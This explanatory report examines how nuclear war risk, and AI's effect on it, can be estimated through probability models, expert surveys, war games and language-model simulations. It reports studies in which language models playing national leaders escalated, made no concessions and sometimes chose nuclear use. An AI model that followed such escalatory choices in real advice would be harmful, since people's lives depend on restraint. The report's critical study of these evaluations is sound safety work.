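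Comparing the two rows is more informative. With the inputs used, the two countries are in a crisis about 0.16 percent of the time, yet crises account for roughly half of the average risk. An hour of crisis would be several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm, which supports the concern that leaders' reactions to false alarms in quiet years are a poor guide to how they would react to one in a crisis.

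### The input with no data

The fourth step has the least evidence. Barrett and colleagues found one case during a calm period in which a leader faced a serious false warning. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American submarine missile, and the Russian leadership decided not to respond. Laplace's rule with one trial and no launches gives 1/3, so the model assumes leaders launch after one in three such warnings on average.

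With no case found for crises, the model treats every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages 50 percent. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but it makes half of the model's total risk depend on a number nobody has measured. If the true figure were 1 percent, the crisis part of the risk would be one-fiftieth as large.

Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that a false alarm reaches the leader partly from the number of earlier false alarms that did not. Another odd consequence of this method is that if false alarms had been half as common, the calculated risk would have fallen by less than half, because there would also have been less evidence that officers stop them.

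### What it would take to add AI

To include AI in this model, an analyst could not simply attach one more branch, because AI might change almost every existing input.

| Input | How AI might change it | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | Fewer familiar errors, some new ones | Old and new software run on the same recorded sensor data |
| Chance that a second sensor agrees | Higher if the same software or training data serves both | Tests with deliberate faults |
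| Time needed to explain an alarm | Shorter, or longer if officers can't trace the program's reasons | Timed exercises with real crews |
| Frequency of crises | Either direction, through conventional war or disinformation | Very little |
| Chance that a leader launches | Either direction | No real cases |

The first three rows are ordinary engineering questions that a government could study now. If software halved the average time needed to explain an alarm, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, the chance that a submarine alarm would still be unexplained at the deadline would fall from 40 percent to 16 percent.

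But the effect in the last row could cancel it. In an invented example, AI halves the number of false alarms, but shared software doubles the chance that two sensors wrongly agree. These effects offset each other, so the change in risk depends on the leader. The risk halves if AI makes the leader half as likely to launch on a false warning, and doubles if it makes the leader twice as likely. Better data on the sensors would not settle whether AI had made war more or less likely.

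The analyst would also have to drop the assumption that most inputs vary independently. A program that speeds up an adversary's conventional attack might make a crisis more likely, shorten the time for decisions and frighten the leader, all at once.

### Asking experts for their own probabilities

When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask experts for their own estimates, a method called expert elicitation. Governments already act on such estimates. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 American intelligence saw a 50 percent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson.

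*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists. The researchers asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys, one on the causes of such a catastrophe and one on policies to prevent it. A separate group of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

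| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The specialists' median works out to about 0.25 percent a year over the period, and the superforecasters' to about 0.05 percent. Both are well below Laplace's 1.2 percent, but they are for a much larger event than the use of a single weapon.

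The superforecasters' record is only weak support for their estimates of nuclear risk. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, about events common enough to provide regular feedback, and nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. Because of this, Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the median specialist's answer. The specialists who predicted this worst gave a median risk of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the best third and 0.5 percent for the middle third. This test may identify people who are out of touch with their colleagues, but it can't show that the colleagues are right.

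Such forecasts are hard to check. In 2005, a survey for Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was within ten years. Their median answer was 20 percent, and no attack occurred. That doesn't refute the forecast, because even if it was right, there was an 80 percent chance of no attack. Barrett and colleagues, who used the survey for their estimate of nuclear terrorism, thought its design had probably pushed the answers upwards.

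Williams and colleagues also asked about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and would suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median specialist thought the policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. Nobody whose answers they analysed thought it would increase the risk, although 22 percent of the specialists expected no effect.

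This figure should not be used as AI's share of nuclear risk, although no published number comes closer. The policy would leave AI in conventional forces untouched, and cooperation between the five governments might reduce the danger in ways unrelated to AI. Multiplying the medians also gives the wrong reduction. Twenty percent of a 5 percent risk is one percentage point, but the specialists' median reduction was half a point, because the specialists who gave the median answer to one question were not those who gave the median answer to the other.

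Later projects show more clearly how much forecasters disagree. The Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in 2024 with 36 experts, who considered imaginary crises in 2029 involving the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and the experts estimated the chance that it would escalate from one threshold to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. The organisers reported an "extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attributed mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works. They also cite eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, with the highest estimate about four million times the lowest.

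Other forecasters have turned to questions whose answers can eventually be checked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, produced with the forecasting platform Metaculus, includes a question on whether the United States or China will have put an artificial neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, judged by what is public in 2038. The ten-year delay sensibly allows for secrecy, but the answer will come too late for decisions made now.

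*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, covers AI harms in general. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. A cyberattack or an industrial accident could meet that definition, so the figures can't be converted into a nuclear risk.

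### Which calculations survive weak numbers

Hellman estimated the overall failure rate of deterrence at roughly 1 percent a year. He wanted a more authoritative figure, so he proposed that leading scientific bodies work out the rate. According to a committee member writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, this proposal led to a study that Congress ordered from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

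The result, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), is mainly about method. It examines the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches and the public assumptions behind American strategy, and it treats uncertainty about events and their outcomes as part of risk. That is less than Hellman asked for, but a single official failure rate would have depended on the same unmeasured inputs. This report is based on unclassified information, and the public has only an abbreviated version of a second report, so officials may have evidence that outsiders lack.

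Even weak evidence can rule out some estimates, as 81 years without nuclear war do for an annual risk of 10 percent. This bound requires no theory of how wars start, but it describes only the past average and can't show how a technology that arrived last year affects the risk.

Probability models can also show which unknowns matter. When Barrett and colleagues tested their model, the results depended heavily on decision times, the number of threat assessment conferences and the chance that leaders would launch, and hardly at all on the rate of nuclear terrorism. A government that can fund only one study should therefore study how long its officers take to explain an alarm, rather than seek a better estimate of terrorism.

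Comparisons between measures are more reliable still, because an unknown that affects both options equally does not change which is better. Barrett and colleagues compared two proposals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent. If both instead lowered their alert level half of the time, it fell to 0.5 percent. Moving the submarines also reduced the risk more when the researchers assumed that leaders would launch only in a crisis. This advantage does not depend much on how likely leaders are to launch, since the researchers assumed that neither measure would change that.

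AI used for advice fails this condition because its purpose is to change what leaders decide. An analyst can still calculate a break-even point. Software that halves the number of serious false alarms reduces the risk of mistaken war as long as it makes leaders less than twice as likely to act on the ones that remain. Officials can debate whether that is plausible, and design exercises to test it, without agreeing on the total risk.

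Calculating a single figure for AI's contribution would require estimating the risk with AI and subtracting an estimate of the risk without it. If the estimates were 1.1 and 0.9 percent a year, the difference would be 0.2 percentage points. But the model that best represents the uncertainty in its estimates puts the risk anywhere from 0.02 to 7 percent, without including AI. A small change in one guess about how a frightened president would behave could make that 0.2-point difference negative.

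## Can war games and simulations replace the missing history?

To show that AI had doubled a small risk of nuclear use, researchers would need over a thousand crises with AI and as many without it. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), a study of how uncrewed aircraft affect escalation, notes that nobody can watch the same real event both with and without a new technology. War games can't supply real crises, but their organisers can write one crisis, change a single detail for some of the teams and compare what the teams do.

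A ministry or institute typically runs a war game once, to explore a problem, and gives every player the same information. If the players use a nuclear weapon, an observer can't tell whether the cause was the technology, the scenario or one forceful player. To isolate the technology's effect, the organisers need to create two versions of the game that differ only in the technology, run each several times, and assign players at random so that forceful players are equally likely to end up in either version.

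### A drone, a crew and a way into the enemy's computers

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. In his scenario, an imaginary country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for its commander, while a note-taker recorded the discussion.

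All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights. The notes help explain the difference. The three teams that chose strikes all wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again, and two wanted to punish it, while the drone teams expressed neither wish. Fear of escalation explains less, because two of the teams that chose strikes had worried about it too.

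Seven games are too few for most statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. A handful of games can still reveal a very large effect, though it would probably miss a modest one. Suppose the crew made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway. There are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven, so the chance that those three would be the three teams given the crewed version is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

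Two real events fit the game's result. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly respond. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents differed in other ways, so they can't show on their own that the crew explains Russia's response, which is why the game is useful. But the game would be harder to trust if Russia had responded more strongly to the loss of the drone.

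Uncrewed aircraft are only loosely related to nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) addressed it more directly, using a war game about cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with 580 players. The game varied whether a team's own NC3 had a weakness that hackers could exploit and whether the team could break into its rival's. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts four to six people in a group and gives them roles such as head of state. At that size, the players would have formed about 100 to 145 groups, far more than Lin-Greenberg's seven.

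The game tested three rival predictions. Uncertainty about the technology might frighten leaders into striking first, or it might make them cautious. Alternatively, leaders who felt certain of their cyberweapons might become dangerously bold about attacking the enemy's nuclear forces.

Schneider and colleagues found that fearing a weakness in their own system gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that could break into a rival's system planned more aggressive campaigns against that rival's nuclear forces. Weakness had a slower effect. It encouraged teams to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, which is evidence against the claim that leaders would never hand over the decision.

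This usefully corrects the common picture of a frightened leader who must "use it or lose it". It also fits Favaro and Williams's argument that new weapons gave Russia a false sense of supremacy before it invaded Ukraine. Because the game's organisers decided which teams had which capability, they can separate confidence from fear in a way that a historian of the invasion can't.

### Taking a machine's advice, and facing its threats

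Players had no AI adviser in either game. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to one. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI program, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied their description of the adviser's competence.

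Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. If warning crews behave the same way, a short introductory course might make them more likely to accept a machine's mistake. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on how they judged the aircraft.

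Overall scores can also hide automation bias. In a hypothetical test, an officer working alone identifies 70 percent of aircraft correctly, and a program identifies 90 percent. If the officer always follows the program, the errors in 1,000 cases fall from 300 to 100, but the officer no longer catches any of the program's mistakes. Tests for missile warning should therefore measure how often people reject bad advice separately from how often they are right.

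In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz studied how a nuclear threat looks to the country receiving it. They ran survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, varying whether an automated system backed the threat and measuring how credible and effective it seemed. Under some conditions, automation made the threat more convincing. The reasoning comes from Thomas Schelling, who argued that a threat gains force when the person making it can no longer back down.

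If that is right, a government might have a reason to automate even if it knew that automation was dangerous. But survey participants can take the automation as given, whereas a rival in a real crisis would have to decide whether the system existed, since a government could claim to have one it had never built.

### Language models in the leader's chair

National security officials are busy, and a game with hundreds of them is expensive. A large language model can play as often as a researcher can pay for. Some researchers study how the models themselves behave, because armed forces may turn to the same models for advice. Others hope to use them as stand-ins for human leaders, which requires the much stronger assumption that the models behave as those leaders would.

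*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early study in which eight imaginary nations, all run by the same language model, chose among 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. All five escalated at times, often suddenly, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the two weeks.

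Nuclear actions were rare for the four models whose developers had trained them to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took them in at most 0.21 percent of their choices. Because GPT-3.5's eight nations took nearly 600 actions in a simulation, that rate amounts to 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the safety training, chose a nuclear action about 7 percent of the time. Developers replaced all five models long ago, so the rates are now only of historical interest. The gap between GPT-4-Base and the other four is more informative, because it shows that the developer's choices can matter more than the crisis itself.

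In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

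In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, not even a symbolic one. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. Threats often failed too, with the opponent backing down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied the most. It reached the level Payne labels "tactical use" in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Payne reasonably concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another. But he can't show that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios also differed. The games without a deadline were about alliances and shifting power, while those with one were about scarce minerals, a military standoff, an expected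 first strike and the survival of the regime. A clean test would run the same scenario with and without the deadline.

All three models now have successors, as Payne expected. He also warned that 21 games were too few to establish all his findings with statistical confidence.

### What "95 percent" means

Computer Weekly's article on Payne's tournament, *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, first reports that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios, then gives the same figure for "nuclear signalling". It also gives GPT-5.2's rate of tactical nuclear use as 79 percent, but in Payne's results that is Gemini's rate, and GPT-5.2's is 64 percent.

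Some of the confusion comes from the paper, where 95 percent appears with two meanings. With only 21 games, it is easy to turn the percentages back into counts:

| What happened in the game | Games out of 21 |
|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear signal | 21 (100%) |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 20 (95%) |
| At least one side reached the "tactical use" level or higher | 20 (95%) |
| At least one side reached the "strategic threat" level or higher | 16 (76%) |
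| A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war | 1 (5%) |

Even the third row can include threats as well as nuclear strikes. Payne gives each option a number, hidden from the models, and counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. A limited nuclear strike is 450, but two higher options, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities or launch a final strike. A model that made such a threat without launching a weapon would still be counted as having used one.

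Payne mentions three cases in which states made strategic threats without the full consequences of nuclear war. If these came from three separate games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, the number of games with nuclear use would fall to 17, or 81 percent. So it is fair to say that nuclear weapons were used in about 80 to 95 percent of games, and "nuclear strikes in 95 percent" is the top of that range. Almost none of the nuclear use was all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the program's accident rule raised its choice from a lower level.

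### The same model in a different test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a much calmer picture. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation. In each escalation scenario, a model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

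The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. At least six of the eight now have newer replacements. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use from 8 percent of the time (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Nearly all of those answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never chose it.

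GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain all of the gap. Some of it comes from what the researchers counted. Jensen and colleagues report a share of answers, while Payne's headline figures are shares of games. His average game lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If every decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

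1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 48 percent

A low rate of nuclear use per answer can therefore add up to a nearly even chance of nuclear use over a long crisis. That is still well below the rate in Payne's games, so the difference in design also matters. His models played many turns against an opponent that retaliated, and each game ended with a winner, whereas the benchmark asked for a single choice.

The benchmark's most practical finding is that models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For about a quarter of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency does not prove restraint, since Gemini was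 the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the pressure added to the scenario. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues rightly decline to call the difference between countries a bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies.

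The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. Payne ran his games only in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out. According to Jensen and colleagues, that study found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A human adviser's recommendations might also change with the language, but few people would expect them to change that much.

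### Do models play like experts?

The benchmark has no human answers, so it can't show whether 8 or 23 percent is high by human standards. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts playing in teams and to language models simulating such teams. The game had no nuclear options.

The models and the people broadly agreed, but differed in particular actions. Payne's summary is that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues write more cautiously that the models "can be more aggressive", depending on the model and the instructions. They also found that it made no significant difference whether the models played pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and that the simulated discussions between team members were unrealistically harmonious.

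A model that produces a plausible decision without plausible disagreement is a poor replacement for human players. In Lin-Greenberg's games, the arguments within each team showed why the death of a crew led to strikes. Such a model would leave out that evidence, which made the human games worth running. It would also misrepresent a cabinet in which one cautious minister might change the outcome.

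### What might not carry over to a real crisis

External validity is the degree to which a result from a game, experiment or simulation holds in the real situation. The most obvious threat to it is that players bear no consequences. Lin-Greenberg accepts that low stakes may make people more willing to take risks. But low stakes could also make players more restrained, since imaginary deaths cause less anger than real ones. Real officers who had lost four colleagues might have favored strikes even more than his players did.

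The form of the game may matter for the same reason. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research by John Emery, who found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. He thought that players showed restraint when a realistic game made them feel the weight of the decision. Payne suggests that his language models may have treated small nuclear strikes as ordinary tools because they lacked fear. He also offers a more troubling explanation, that people might do the same under enough pressure, and that no crisis since 1945 has put them under that much. His games can't distinguish between the two explanations.

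Game designers also have to assume part of the answer. In Schneider's game, the organisers gave some teams a cyberweapon. A real leader would hear from an intelligence agency that the weapon would probably work, and might not believe it. The designers of a game about AI warning would likewise have to decide how accurate the program is, how it reports uncertainty and when the officers consult it, which are among the things people most want to know.

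Payne's rules show how much a game's design can affect its results. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A large enough lead ended the game, and some games ended with a nuclear strike that won outright. Strategic nuclear threats had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models received the results of every earlier turn, though not the numbers used to score the actions. A model that never made concessions may simply have been responding to results in which concessions lost territory.

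The wording also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. It would have been more surprising if they had ignored this. Payne's results are good evidence of what the models do when escalation is advantageous, but weak evidence of whether they would escalate when it isn't.

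Models add another problem, because they learned about nuclear crises from the same small literature that researchers now want to test. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that scholars of international relations have written more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that the models may have learned from this imbalance. Payne also notes that the training data for his models may include many Cold War works that treat small nuclear weapons as usable.

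Payne reports that the models reasoned in terms of Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", a 1965 scheme that ranks steps from protest to total war. But Payne based his list of options on that scheme, his prompts mentioned rungs and escalation control, and Kahn's ideas appear throughout the strategic literature. The models' use of Kahn's terms therefore shows that they can apply his theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is true.

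### The case for many simulated runs

The best defence of simulation is the more modest claim that it can map the ways a crisis could develop. Leo Keay makes this case in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, and considers prediction the wrong standard for judging simulations. He argues that nuclear theory has always relied on limited evidence from a few crises, some models and a small number of war games, and that refusing to use AI for analysis would mean relying on even less.

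Keay thinks Payne's abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation, so he uses more concrete scenarios, including an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. He supplies a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. He then runs the exercise hundreds of times under different conditions. Nuclear first use tends to occur when one side is about to lose the conventional war in the region but its survival as a state is not yet in doubt. The strikes usually stay limited, and clear victories are rare.

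Keay adds that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. But the materials he gave the model included lessons from war games, and if both methods draw on the same ideas, their agreement is weak confirmation.

Running a simulation more times makes its result more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to what a president would do. If a model chooses nuclear use in 30 percent of 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. That margin describes only how that model behaves with the instructions it was given. The KGB's scoring model had the same weakness, despite its detail.

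Keay is more convincing when he says that simulation makes assumptions visible. A researcher can change one rule in a simulation and see what happens, whereas a historian who believes that fear of defeat drives escalation can't rerun the 1962 crisis without that fear. Payne has published his code, so anyone could rerun the tournament without the reward for escalation. If nuclear use then became rare, the original result would mostly have reflected that rule. If it stayed common, the finding would be much stronger. The test would be useful even if the models don't think like people.

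### Questions a game can answer

Games are best at showing mechanisms. In Schneider's game, for example, confidence in a cyberweapon encouraged bolder plans. Games can also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for, such as a weakness in one area leading to automation in another.

War games can also support comparisons between two versions of a scenario, if the game's artificial features affect both equally. If low stakes make all the players a little reckless, the version with more strikes is probably still the more dangerous one. The comparison is less reliable when an artificial feature changes how players respond to the technology. For example, people may readily accept an AI program's advice when nothing is at stake but become suspicious when millions of lives are, in which case a game would exaggerate automation bias.

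An especially valuable experiment would test whether better warning software makes leaders more likely to act on the false alarms that remain, because the software's benefit depends on this. Researchers could give the same false warning to many teams of experienced officers, add an AI assessment that wrongly confirms it for half of them, and count how many teams recommend a launch. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 200 teams of five in each condition, or nearly 2,000 players, more than three times as many as Schneider had. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, has called for more funding for experimental games on how AI influences people making such decisions.

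Such a study would be expensive, but governments could do it within a few years. It still would not measure how often real leaders would launch. If 20 percent of the teams recommended launching, a president who had just been woken at night could be far less or far more likely to do so, and running the game again with another 2,000 players would not show which.

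## How far can scenarios be trusted when nothing can test them?

A war game at least produces a record of what the players did. Much of the writing on AI and nuclear war relies instead on scenarios, which are accounts of how one event might lead to another until someone uses a nuclear weapon. A scenario can draw attention to a danger nobody had considered, but readers can't check it against a crisis that hasn't happened.

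### One path from AI to nuclear use

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes how AI could help turn a conventional war into a nuclear one that neither side wanted. Escalation is "inadvertent" when one side does something it considers harmless and the other sees it as crossing a serious threshold. Johnson takes his framework from the political scientist Barry Posen, who named three causes in 1991: the security dilemma, confusion about what is happening in a war, and military plans that favour attack. Johnson argues that AI could make all three worse.

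One of his examples is a war between the United States and China. He doesn't number the steps, but the path can be divided into five:

1. The two countries start fighting a conventional war.
2. American forces attack Chinese command systems with AI-assisted cyberweapons, hoping to win that war.
3. The attack also damages systems that China's nuclear forces rely on, because China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces.
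4. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to disarm them.
5. They use nuclear weapons before they lose the ability to do so.

The evidence is much better for some steps in a scenario than for others. Intelligence agencies can investigate in peacetime whether nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. On the risk of misreading, Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections. For the decision to fire, he relies on the psychological finding that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. But in Schneider and colleagues' war game, teams that knew hackers could break into their nuclear command system had no immediate incentive to strike first.

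AI could also make the misreading less likely. Johnson suggests that better warning software might help Beijing tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one.

### Three percent or forty-seven percent

If each step has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3.1 percent, as in the Duluth example. This may sound reassuring, but there are other routes to nuclear war. If there were twenty, each with the same chance and each independent of the rest, the chance that at least one would end in nuclear use is:

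1 − (1 − 0.031)^20 ≈ 47 percent

An analyst could therefore use the same guess to support calm or alarm, depending on how many paths were counted. Small changes to the guess also have large effects:

| Chance of each step | One path | Twenty independent paths |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 47% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 80% |
| 70% | 17% | 97% |

Nobody has the evidence to say whether Chinese leaders would misread such an attack 40 percent of the time or 60 percent. If experts are off by ten percentage points at every step, the total could be 19 percent or 80 percent instead of 47. Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken nuclear war could use recorded false alarms for some of its inputs, but here every input is a guess.

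The paths also overlap. Many published scenarios about the United States and China begin with the same war over Taiwan, and none of them can happen if that war never starts. If all twenty paths share their first step, the chance that at least one occurs falls from 47 to 36 percent, even though each path is still as likely as before. It falls to 23 percent if they share the first two steps, and to about 6 percent if they share the first four.

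The total probability of the twenty paths could be anywhere from 3.1 percent, if they are really one path described in twenty ways, to 62.5 percent, if no two of them could happen together. We therefore learn little from a longer list of scenarios until someone works out how many of them depend on the same events.

Breaking a path into steps is still useful for comparisons. If AI raised the chance of an attack on command systems from 40 to 50 percent and changed nothing else, this path would become a quarter more likely, whatever the other four numbers were. Preventing any one step would also close the path. Johnson proposes, for example, that nuclear-armed states agree not to attack one another's nuclear command systems. If they kept that promise, nobody would need to know how Chinese leaders would have reacted to an attack. But other paths would remain open, and an attacker that didn't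 know which systems were shared might break the promise by accident.

### When an "if" turns into a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised this kind of reasoning in *If and Then* (2007), an article about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that writers often began a sentence with a technology that might one day exist, such as a device for enhancing the brain, and ended it with a consequence they said needed attention now. This led readers to worry about the technology's effects as if it were on its way.

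The nuclear version might be: "If a government gives AI control of its missiles, then a software error could destroy civilisation, so we must urgently make such software safe." This leaves out whether any government would give AI that control, though the conclusion may still be correct.

Johnson's article has a milder form of the same problem. He begins by asking whether AI might increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, and concludes that the tension, confusion and time pressure of modern war "will likely be dramatically increased". He gives plausible reasons but cites no case in which AI had this effect on a nuclear crisis. Readers who see only the conclusion could mistake it for a finding.

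Nordmann also argued that people have a limited amount of concern, so worrying about imaginary futures leaves them less for present problems. This is a fair criticism of some steps in a nuclear scenario, but not all. For example, military analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite images, so studying how its errors might reach a leader doesn't require imagining a new technology.

### Singer's more ordinary dangers

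Singer makes a similar complaint about the study of AI and nuclear war. He begins with the headlines about Payne's tournament and argues that funders have spent millions of dollars studying machines that start nuclear wars, though he thinks no government will let a machine do so. He would rather they studied how AI could lead people to start one through arms racing, miscalculation or speed.

Singer uses a naval example to explain why an AI arms race might be unusually tense. Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912, and Germany launched 17, yet Germany could still fight the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. Singer thinks leaders see AI instead as a race in which the side that falls behind loses everything and may never catch up, so each advance by a rival looks like an emergency.

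He argues that miscalculation is more likely because nobody can count AI capability the way navies count ships. Even a reliable score on a civilian test wouldn't show how well a system would work in battle. He adds that arms races are most dangerous in their early stages, when leaders understand the new weapons least.

His main example of speed is the hypersonic glider, a weapon that separates from a rocket and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound. He says gliders could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten, because they come much closer before defenders detect them. This argument applies more to radar than to warning satellites, which would still detect the rocket's launch. A country with satellites might wait longer for radar to confirm the warning and show where the weapon was going, but one that relied on radar alone would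 lose much more time.

These dangers may well be more likely than a machine ordering a launch. But they are also scenarios, because nobody has shown that AI has brought a leader closer to using a nuclear weapon through any of them. Singer also doesn't show that money taken from one subject would go to the others. Some research, such as an experiment on how officers respond to a machine's bad advice, is relevant to both miscalculation and automated launch.

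### Will leaders always keep the decision?

We should apply the same test to Singer's own forecast. He expects that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to machines "either now or in the future", a claim that covers every nuclear-armed state and has no end date.

His main reason is political. Leaders value their own judgement too highly to give up the most important decision they could face, and voters would punish anyone who proposed doing so. He cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI all or almost all of the time. He thinks authoritarian leaders would be even less willing, because they want to control everything themselves. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

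There are historical reasons for doubt. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter in secret, so public opinion had no chance to stop it. American commanders held advance permission until 1968. That permission went to people, not machines, but it shows that leaders will share the decision if they fear they won't live to make it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz starts from the same fact, that authoritarian leaders often distrust their own soldiers, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A ruler who wanted complete control might prefer a machine because fewer people could then refuse an order to launch. Either account could be true of a particular ruler, and there are too few cases to show which is more common.

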